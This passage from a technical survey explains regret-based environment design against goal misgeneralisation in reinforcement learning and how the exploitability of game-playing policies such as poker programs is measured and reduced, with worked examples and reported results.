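| PLR and ACCEL, estimated regret | Both work at 1% | Work at some shares where randomisation fails | ACCEL does worse than randomisation |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Works down to 0.001% | Works down to 0.001% | Works down to 0.001% |

The failures were mostly due to misgeneralisation rather than incompetence. Policies that did badly in revealing levels still did well in ordinary ones, and in revealing levels they reached the corner, touched the dish or hoarded keys. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

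Longer training helped domain randomisation only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation eventually stopped misgeneralising at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Robustness also depended on how the maze was encoded in the network's input. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which favoured the wrong goal. When the input showed each position once, every method was fairly robust, even with few revealing levels. This fits the first theorem, which proves that a misgeneralising policy can count as nearly optimal but doesn't prove that training will find one.

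Access to revealing levels mattered, as the assumptions suggest. When edits could freely move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no revealing levels in the training distribution. But the designers knew which features to vary. Someone who doesn't suspect that the mouse is learning to head for the corner might never write an edit that moves the cheese.

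The second theorem guarantees low regret in every level, which is a stronger result than a good average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained policies on 122 cheese positions in one Cheese in the Corner maze. More advanced methods succeeded at more positions, but some policies had blind spots, where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere.

They also tried an adversary that minimises return instead of maximising regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in around 80% of the mazes in this adversary's buffer, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. The agent rarely received reward and did badly even in ordinary levels.

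### When the adversary misjudges regret

In Keys and Chests, the more powerful method did worse with estimated regret than training with no adversary. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once. An unskilled agent will sometimes open several chests quickly by luck in ordinary levels, which have ten, but it seldom gets high returns by chance in revealing levels, which have three.

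Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible return is 2.5 in both kinds of level. In a revealing level, the agent averages 1.4 and its best episode earned 1.5, so the estimated regret is 0.1 but the true regret is 1.1. In an ordinary level, it averages 2.0 and its best episode earned 2.4, so the estimated regret is 0.4 and the true regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore prefers the ordinary level, even though its true regret is lower. PLR makes this mistake only with levels it has drawn at random, while ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly prefers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this extra flexibility is why ACCEL was affected more than PLR.

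The problem isn't specific to mice and keys. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimators, MaxMC and positive value loss. MaxMC resembles the estimate above, but compares the best return achieved, $R_{\max}$, with the network's own prediction $V(o_t)$ of its future return at each of $T$ steps:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

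Positive value loss averages, over the steps of an episode, how much better the agent did than predicted, and counts steps where it did worse as zero. That makes it an odd way to look for levels where the agent does badly.

Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC scores rose slightly with success rate, whereas a measure of regret should fall. Positive value loss was very noisy and often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. They suggest the likely cause is that the agent's network predicts returns poorly when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings.

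Training did much better with a score close to exact regret, but only when the method drew solvable levels. This score was the agent's failure rate, which is also 100% in an impossible level.

Their own method, sampling for learnability, does not score levels by regret. If the agent solves a level with probability $s$, the level's learnability score is $s(1-s)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The method beat PLR and ACCEL on several tasks, but it has no regret bound. A solvable level that the agent never solves has the highest possible regret but a learnability of zero, so the method would not prioritize it and the policy could fail there indefinitely.

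To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each policy ten times on each, and selected the levels where it did worst. They then ran the policy on those levels again, because it had done badly on some of them only through bad luck. On the robot task, the methods had similar average success rates but differed clearly on their worst levels. This is a better test than a few hand-made mazes, but it still samples levels instead of searching for the worst ones. If a policy fails on one level in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing every such level.

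Mead and colleagues tried to make the estimate better at finding rare, difficult levels. They added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route, and the agent must fetch the key first. PLR did very badly on test mazes that needed the key when it used MaxMC or positive value loss. Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, starts from a lower bound on regret:

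$$\mathrm{Reg} \ge \max_t\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right) - V(s_0)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$. Suppose it is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.8 after the agent picks up the key, but the agent then gets lost and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, a better policy could always fetch the key and earn at least 0.8 on average, so the regret is at least 0.5. The estimate can capture this regret even if the agent doesn't finish the maze in that episode. The inequality holds if the environment is deterministic and $V$ is exact. In practice, a network estimates $V$, and the final score averages several versions of this quantity over the episode.

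With the new score, PLR became the best of the existing methods on the key mazes. A new generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it did even better, especially in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long. Overestimates of $V$ can give impossible levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has not solved. This rule also removes solvable levels that the agent has never solved, where regret is highest.

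All these estimates can also understate the true regret, because the antagonist's return in PAIRED, the best return achieved so far and the bound above can all fall below the best possible return. An adversary can still use a lower bound on regret to choose training levels, but certifying that worst-case regret is at most 0.1 requires an upper bound. The exact calculation provides one for a given maze, but the estimates do not.

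### Regret that no policy can remove

Exact regret creates a different problem when the agent can't tell some levels apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes where the goal is on the left or right and the agent can't see which. The reward is 1 for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the agent has a regret of 1 that no policy can avoid.

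We can add ordinary mazes, which the agent can recognise and which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. A policy that fails in all of them has a regret of only 0.9 there, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. A policy that guesses in T-mazes and never solves an ordinary maze is therefore a valid minimax regret solution.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to such cases, but the bound gains a term. The loss in deployment can be as large as $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the lowest possible worst-case regret minus the lowest possible average regret in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, $g$ is $1 - 0 = 1$. The best return there is 0.9, so the bound doesn't rule out the agent losing all of it.

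Beukman and colleagues respond with a refined objective. Their procedure first finds a minimax regret policy and fixes its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. It then minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels, changing behaviour only in other situations, and repeats until it has covered all levels. The original bound still holds because behaviour doesn't change in the levels already covered. Worst-case regret in the remaining levels can't increase, because keeping the old policy is always an option. In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes and learns to solve ordinary ones. But if an ordinary maze begins exactly like a T-maze, the agent must behave there as it does in the T-maze, even if another action would work better.

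Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a sequence of PLR buffers. In one test, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. When it could see which lever was correct, it received 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. When it could not, the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing when the correct lever is hidden has an average regret of about 19.7, while always choosing wrongly when it is visible has a regret of 2. PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on cases where the correct lever was hidden, and it chose more or less at random even when the lever was visible. ReMiDi chose correctly every time it could see the answer. On a simulated four-legged robot, with similar unanswerable tasks mixed in, ReMiDi reached a return of 257, compared with −50 for PLR.

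Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, and say that it has rarely been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because current methods measure regret imperfectly. Better estimators could therefore make the problem more common. The algorithm also needs information about which situations can arise in which levels, which was possible to compute in these tests but may not be in larger ones. Like the original bound, the refined one holds only if training reaches equilibrium at each stage.

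### Does the training converge?

PAIRED trains neural networks on both sides, so it faces the cycling and the hard search problems that affect minimax training in general. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, simplify the adversary's side. Their adversary assigns a probability $y_i$ to each of $N$ fixed levels and receives a bonus for spreading them out:

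$$\min_{\pi}\max_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\theta_i) + \tau H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \ln y_i$$

With the bonus, the adversary's problem has a single best answer for any given policy, and gradient steps can find it efficiently. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, the method provably reaches a policy where the gradient of this smoothed worst case is smaller than any chosen $\varepsilon$. The number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, so making the gradient ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many steps.

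This is the first convergence guarantee for environment design, but it doesn't establish the regret bound, because a policy with a tiny gradient may still have high regret. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training meets the condition, and that may not be the final one. The bonus matters less, since it changes the worst case by at most $\tau \ln N$, or about 0.07 with 1,000 levels and $\tau = 0.01$.

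The fixed set of levels creates a larger gap. If revealing levels make up 0.1% of a random generator's output, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the theorem does not cover misgeneralisation. To avoid problems like this, the practical version of the method replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, but the proof assumes a fixed set. Monette and colleagues also drop some of the theorem's conditions on the network and the gradient estimates, because keeping them made results worse.

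In a repeat of Rutherford and colleagues' worst-level test, on a standard maze task where regret could be computed exactly, the practical version with exact regret still clearly beat every alternative, including learnability sampling. In a harder task without exact regret, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability as the score, and the convergence theorem does not apply to that version.

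## How is the worst case of a game-playing policy measured?

Once a policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, so finding a best response to it is a single-player problem. In a small game, a computer can find the best response exactly and calculate the policy's exploitability. In a large game, researchers have to build the strongest attacker they can, and its winnings give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

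### An exact best response in three-card poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

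Suppose the first player's policy always bets with a king, bets with a jack half the time as a bluff, and never bets with a queen. If the second player bets after a check, the policy folds a jack and calls with a queen half the time. Finding the second player's best response takes three steps:

1. Walk down the game tree and multiply the probability of each deal by the probabilities of the policy's actions so far. The product is the reach probability.
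2. Group the situations that the second player can't tell apart. Each group is an information set, which here consists of the second player's own card and the first player's action.
3. In each information set, add up the payoffs of each action, weighted by reach probability, and keep the action with the highest total.

For example, the second player may hold a queen and face a bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. The policy always bets with a king, so the reach probability for a hidden king is 1/6. For a jack it is 1/12, because the policy bets with it only half the time. Calling loses 2 chips to the king and wins 2 from the jack, for a total of −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6. Folding loses 1 chip in either case, for a total of −1/4, so calling is better.

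| Second player's card | First player's action | Hidden card and reach probability | Value of each action, in chips | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet | King 2/12 | Call −4/12, fold −2/12 | Fold |
| Queen | Bet | King 2/12, jack 1/12 | Call −2/12, fold −3/12 | Call |
| King | Bet | Jack 1/12 | Call 2/12, fold −1/12 | Call |
| Jack | Check | Queen 2/12 | Bet −1/12, check −2/12 | Bet |
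| Queen | Check | Jack 1/12 | Bet 1/12, check 1/12 | Either |
| King | Check | Jack 1/12, queen 2/12 | Bet 4/12, check 3/12 | Bet |

The values of the best actions add up to 2/12, so the best response wins 1/6 of a chip per hand on average. The second player wins 1/18 in equilibrium, so the policy's exploitability is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9 of a chip per hand.

The calculation must choose one action per information set. If the second player could fold a queen against a king but call with it against a jack, the calculated winnings would be 1/3 of a chip, twice the most that an opponent who can't see the hidden card could win.

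In longer games, the calculation works backwards from the final decisions, so the value of an early action reflects the best play that can follow it.

### Why the cost grows

The calculation visits every state of the game once, and each extra card, bet or round multiplies the number of states. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker and 288 in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of ordinary poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets.

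*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) shows how to compute an exact best response in limit hold'em, which researchers had for years thought infeasible. The paper estimates that visiting every state would take ten years, even at three billion states per second. Its method takes 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

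Much of the saving is possible because the fixed policy's actions don't depend on the attacker's cards. Its reach probabilities are therefore the same whichever of up to 1,326 possible hands the attacker holds, so the program can evaluate all those hands together while walking a much smaller tree of public events, such as bets and shared cards. At the end of play, it sorts the possible hands by strength so that it can make one pass through the list instead of comparing every pair. Treating equivalent suits as the same shrinks the tree by another factor of 21.5.

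These shortcuts don't make the calculation practical for no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes and the game can have more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. A slow policy can also make the calculation impractical, because it requires the policy's action probabilities at every decision point. Bowling and colleagues could not measure the worst case of PsOpti4, a limit hold'em program from 2003, because it takes too long to act. Exact calculation remains practical for smaller games, and Rudolph and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare deep learning methods.

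### Tournament results and exploitability

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A program that folds every hand loses 750 mbb, while a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb.

Johanson and colleagues measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities from 135 to 422 mbb. Match results had shown little of this range. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mbb, yet it beat a version of Hyperborean with an exploitability of 135 mbb by about 3 mbb. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb, although a best response could win 399 mbb from PULPO.

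A two-player zero-sum game can favor one seat even when the players are equally good, and the value of limit hold'em was unknown in 2011. The calculation avoids needing this value by averaging over both seats, because the game is symmetric and has a value of zero when players alternate seats.

### Solving a simplified game

Most of these programs played hold'em using a near-equilibrium policy computed for a smaller game that grouped similar hands together. For no-limit poker, designers also limited the smaller game to a few bet sizes and translated any other bet into the nearest one allowed. The smaller game is called an abstraction, and designers generally assumed that a finer abstraction would produce a less exploitable policy.

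*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable policy, even in the small poker game Leduc hold'em. In the limit version, the first player's policy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand when neither player could distinguish a private jack from a queen, and 359.9 when both could distinguish all three ranks. In a no-limit version, adding a pot-sized bet to an abstraction that otherwise allowed only all-in bets raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3.

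They illustrate the cause with a small matrix game. The row player chooses A or B and receives the payoff shown, which the column player wants to keep low:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player can guarantee at most about 5.33. In an abstraction that contains only B and c, the row player has to choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If a finer abstraction adds A but still leaves out d, the row player switches to A because it earns 8 against an opponent who can only play c. In the full game, the column player can answer A with d, and the row player gets 0.

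An abstract game may have several equilibria, so an unlucky choice among them could have explained the results. Waugh and colleagues therefore calculated the least exploitable equilibrium in each card abstraction. The equilibrium from the finer abstraction was still more exploitable, at 357.7 against 272.2 for the coarser one.

Refining a player's abstraction is provably safe if the opponent keeps every option of the full game. In limit Leduc, with the opponent represented in full, the player's exploitability fell from 219.3 when it could not distinguish any private cards to 55.2 when it could distinguish all three ranks. But representing one player in full required too many computing resources for the large games of the time.

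Results in limit hold'em were better than these examples suggested. Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands, and in each case larger abstractions gave less exploitable policies. But they found another problem during training. Exploitability in the abstract game kept falling, consistent with the convergence theorem, which applied to that game. In the full game, exploitability dropped quickly and then rose slowly and steadily. They describe this as a form of overfitting.

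Training with altered payoffs could make a policy slightly less exploitable. In one abstraction, an equilibrium had an exploitability of 267.2 mbb. When Johanson and colleagues gave the winner of each hand a 7% bonus during training, the resulting policy's exploitability in the original game was 261.4 mbb. They suggest that the changed payoffs may have masked some of the abstraction's errors.

### How limit hold'em was essentially solved

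In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a policy computed for limit hold'em without grouping strategically different hands. Its exploitability was 0.986 mbb. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores and needed 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" sets 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand as the threshold for calling the game "essentially" solved. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is around 5 big blinds, so the average over that many hands still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 mbb. An opponent playing a perfect best response to a policy with an exploitability of 1 mbb would therefore have roughly a one-in-20 chance of being behind after those 61 million hands.

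Exact measurement also helped Bowling and colleagues choose the latest policy over the average one, which was more exploitable in this run.

Their 2017 article compares Cepheus with earlier programs from the University of Alberta:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
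| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but it was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about exploitability.

CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but searched for the abstract policy that was least exploitable in the real game. This is the safe case that Waugh and colleagues had identified, and it cut exploitability by almost two-thirds. Matches against Cepheus showed no clear difference between the two programs, because the margins of error were about 2.5 mbb. An equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so losing little to one is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

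### Local best response

The three best no-limit programs in the 2016 competition were also close, finishing within 24 mbb of one another. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response to test such programs. This attacker plays ordinary hands and looks only one action ahead.

The attacker has access to the policy's action probabilities. It starts by treating all the policy's possible hands as equally likely. After each action by the policy, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the policy would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the exact probability that the policy holds each hand.

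To value a bet, the attacker assumes that the policy will either fold immediately or call, with no further betting. Let $f$ be the chance that the policy folds, $w$ the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold, $P$ the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call and $a$ the extra amount bet. The estimated value is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right]$$

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is nothing to call, and the attacker considers a bet of 10. The policy would fold 60% of the time. The attacker has a 10% chance of winning against the hands that call and a 30% chance against those that fold. Betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (2 − 9) = 3.2 chips. The attacker's overall chance of winning is 22%, so checking is worth only 2.2 chips, and the attacker bluffs.

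Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and two of the top three programs from 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested a program that distinguished every card but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb. In the settings marked "late", the attacker only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized or all-in bets, late | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, late |
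|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Each of the first four programs lost more than 3,180 mbb to its strongest attacker, with 97.5% confidence. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much. Pot-sized and all-in bets were enough to cause most of the losses, so the attack did not rely on strange bets. Lisý and Bowling conclude that these programs' main weakness was the way they grouped cards. The full-card program avoided that weakness, but it had to leave out most bet sizes to keep its game small, and an attacker could exploit this by using the missing sizes.

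They couldn't test the competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8. They expected it to be highly exploitable because it used purification, which removes most of the randomness from a policy.

### Training an attacker

Local best response relies on poker rules, such as folding and comparing hands. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general method, ISMCTS-BR, which combines tree search with reinforcement learning. The search tries possible continuations from the current situation. A neural network trained on earlier games against the same policy guides the search towards the promising ones.

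In games where the exact best response could also be calculated, the learned attacker came close to it. The attacker also exploited strong agents based on AlphaZero, a method that learns games such as chess and Go by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. An agent can play well against itself and still have weaknesses in positions that self-play seldom produces, as researchers later found with Go programs.

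Learning makes the method usable in more games but brings back the adversary gap. A larger network, a longer search or a different random start might produce a stronger attacker, and there is usually no exact answer to compare the result with.

### Why a failed attack proves little

No opponent that follows the rules can win more than a best response, so the amount an opponent wins beyond what it would win under equilibrium play is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If the opponent wins nothing extra, either the policy is strong or the opponent may be too weak to exploit it.

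In the Kuhn example, suppose the attacker plays the best response, except that it folds a queen to every bet and never bluffs with a jack. It then breaks even, although an equilibrium player in the same seat would win 1/18 of a chip. The measured lower bound on exploitability is therefore −1/18, while the true value is 1/9.

The same thing happened in the no-limit tests. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, local best response lost 536 mbb to the full-card program, yet a full best response limited to the same bets would have won 90. Against Hyperborean 2013, an attacker with 56 bet sizes in every round won 619 mbb. Preventing the attacker from betting in the first two rounds raised its winnings to 5,062, because it had been betting too much before it had enough information about the hidden cards. If Lisý and Bowling had tried only the first setting, Hyperborean would have looked less exploitable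 than a program that always folds.

An upper bound on exploitability requires an attacker at least as strong as every legal opponent. One way to get such an attacker is to let it see the hidden cards. In the Kuhn example, this attacker wins 1/3 of a chip, so exploitability is at most 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18. This bound is valid but two and a half times the true value. In full poker, where seeing the other player's cards is a huge advantage, a bound computed this way would be nearly useless.

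Sampling error can make even a measured lower bound too high. Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands for each test and still had margins of error of around 100 mbb. Those margins hardly affect a result of 3,000 mbb, but they would hide a weakness as small as Cepheus's.

### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A best response uses complete knowledge of the policy. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without that knowledge was unlikely to win the full 135 mbb from the best program they tested. An attacker who can copy the policy and practise against it is closer to the worst case.

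A policy's worst-case result is also a poor guide to how much it wins against weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a Leduc hold'em agent to use its opponents' earlier hands. Against a set of deliberately flawed players, the agent won about 1 big blind per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent trained only against copies of itself.

Because exploitability is an average, it also doesn't limit how quickly or badly a policy can lose a single game. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program for this game that aims for near-equilibrium play. Obscuro can lose after making only two moves, even though it beat the top-ranked human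 player 16–4 and won 1,000 games in a row against random moves.

White moves a pawn to c4, and Obscuro occasionally answers by moving a pawn to d5, which opens a diagonal to its king. White's queen moves to a4, where Obscuro can't see it. If Obscuro then pushes its pawn to d4, the queen captures the king. Any opponent who knows these moves has some chance of winning this way, however badly they play otherwise.

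Leaving the king open isn't necessarily a mistake. After the pawn reaches d5, no reply protects both the king and the pawn, so always guarding the king would let other opponents win the pawn. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because one side had left its king open to a queen on this kind of diagonal. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably consistent with optimal play.

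Obscuro's developers did not measure its exploitability in the full game. Within its own search tree, the players could typically gain about half a pawn by deviating from the computed policies. But the tree starts from a sample of at most a few hundred possible positions, out of as many as a million, and the omitted positions may matter. An opponent could exploit errors outside the tree, so the half-pawn figure doesn't bound even Obscuro's average result against a worst-case opponent.

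## Do algorithms with convergence proofs train less exploitable networks?

In the largest exact comparison so far, algorithms derived from methods that provably reach equilibrium did not train less exploitable networks than general-purpose algorithms, and several did much worse. Rudolph and colleagues trained networks with seven algorithms and calculated how exploitable each network was. The convergence proofs assume exact steps, but the neural versions only estimate them.

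### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average policy. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock. Paper is the best response, so after two rounds each player's average is half rock and half paper. Paper is also the best response to that mixture, so after three rounds the average is one-third rock and two-thirds paper. The exploitability of the average falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 over these rounds.

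The guaranteed convergence to zero may be very slow. Rudolph and colleagues note that the best known bound on the number of rounds is exponential. Each round also requires computing a best response, which in a large game is a full reinforcement learning problem.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains two networks at once. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns the average policy by imitating a stored sample of the first network's actions. In the usual settings, the agent follows the best-response network 10% of the time and the average-policy network otherwise. The opponent's average policy keeps changing while the best-response network is still learning to beat it, so neither the best response nor the average policy is exact.

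### Double oracle

Double oracle keeps a growing list of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Work out the payoff of every policy on the list against every other. These payoffs define a small game, called the metagame, in which a move is a choice of policy.
2. Solve the metagame for an equilibrium mixture of the listed policies.
3. Find a best response to that mixture in the full game and add it to the list.

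In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with only rock first gains paper, the best response to rock. The equilibrium of the metagame between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the exploitability is still 1. The list then gains scissors, the best response to paper. With all three moves on the list, the equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability, and the exploitability drops to 0.

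The method provably reaches equilibrium because it can stop only when no policy in the full game beats the mixture. But some games require an exponential number of best responses, and as the example shows, exploitability may stay at its maximum until the last missing policy is added.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the neural version of double oracle, trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates the metagame's payoffs from sampled games. With 1,000 games per pair of policies, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the standard error of a payoff is at most about 0.03. Failing to find a best response is a bigger problem than this sampling error. In rock-paper-scissors, if training against rock doesn't discover paper, the metagame contains only rock and appears to be solved. The adversary gap then affects training as well as testing.

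### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) improves the decision at each information set separately, without calculating best responses. It uses the payoff of each action, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that set.

In the Kuhn poker example, these values were −4/24 of a chip for calling and −6/24 for folding when the second player held a queen and faced a bet. If the player currently calls half the time, the average is −5/24. The regret for an action is its value minus this average, so calling has a regret of 1/24 and folding has −1/24. CFR adds up these regrets over all rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. For example, totals of 3, 1 and −2 would give three actions probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

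Low regret at every information set implies low regret in the whole game, so the average policy approaches equilibrium. Deep CFR trains one network to predict the regrets and another to imitate the average policy (*Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, 2025).

Learning regrets from sampled games is difficult because the algorithm must correct for how likely each sample was. A line of play with five choices among five equally likely actions has probability 1/3,125, so the algorithm must multiply its payoff by 3,125. A few such samples can dominate the training data. ESCHER, a later method, avoids these multipliers by training a network to predict the value of each full history of play. But while it collects data, the player whose regrets it is estimating must choose actions uniformly at random. Rudolph and colleagues point out that random play makes it hard to cover the situations that matter.

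### Regularised policy gradients

Policy gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that did better than expected, and they usually cycle when both players use them. Regularisation stops the cycling by penalising policies that move away from a reference policy $\rho$. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta} \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi \,\|\, \rho)\right]$$

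Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The middle term keeps each step small, and the last term pulls the policy towards the reference.

The pull towards the reference also leaves a permanent error. If the reference $\rho$ is uniform, MMD converges to a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$. With two actions, one worth 0.1 less than the other, and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the policy still chooses the worse action 12% of the time.

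Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) removes this error by moving the reference. It builds the penalty into the payoffs, solves the resulting game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. If the action values in the example stay the same, the worse action's probability falls from 12% to 1.8% after one change of reference and to 0.2% after another. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) reports that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD with a fixed reference is proven to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium. Players in that equilibrium keep making small mistakes, so MMD's exploitability does not approach zero.

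| Method in table form | What the proof establishes | Neural version | What the neural version estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | The average policy approaches equilibrium | NFSP | Best responses and the average |
| Double oracle | The metagame mixture reaches equilibrium | PSRO | Best responses and metagame payoffs |
| CFR | The average policy approaches equilibrium | Deep CFR, ESCHER | Regrets and the average |
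| Regularisation with a moving reference | The last policy approaches equilibrium | R-NaD | Action values and each regularised solution |
| Regularisation with a fixed reference | The last policy approaches a quantal response equilibrium | MMD | Action values and the update itself |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), probably the most widely used policy gradient method, was not designed for games, but Rudolph and colleagues noticed that it has counterparts to all three terms in MMD. PPO raises expected return, gives a bonus for entropy (spreading probability over several actions), and limits the size of each update. They therefore expected PPO to work about as well as MMD if tuned properly.

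Some convergence proofs now exist for policy-gradient methods in games with hidden information. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* proves that the best policy reached during training approaches equilibrium, though that policy may not be the last one. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves convergence for regularised players who update in turn. These results make it less surprising that simple methods can work, but they don't bound the exploitability of a particular PPO network.

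### Seven algorithms in five games

Researchers had mostly compared algorithms by measuring exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, or by playing programs against each other in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

Four of the games are forms of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board where players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges. In the ordinary versions, called Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, a player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another, while in the "abrupt" versions that player loses the turn. The fifth game is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game played here with two five-sided dice per player.

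They compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD with MMD, PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random starts each. They then retrained the best five combinations with ten new random starts, so that the results would not depend on a lucky tuning run. In total, they did 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, all with the same network size and 10 million training steps.

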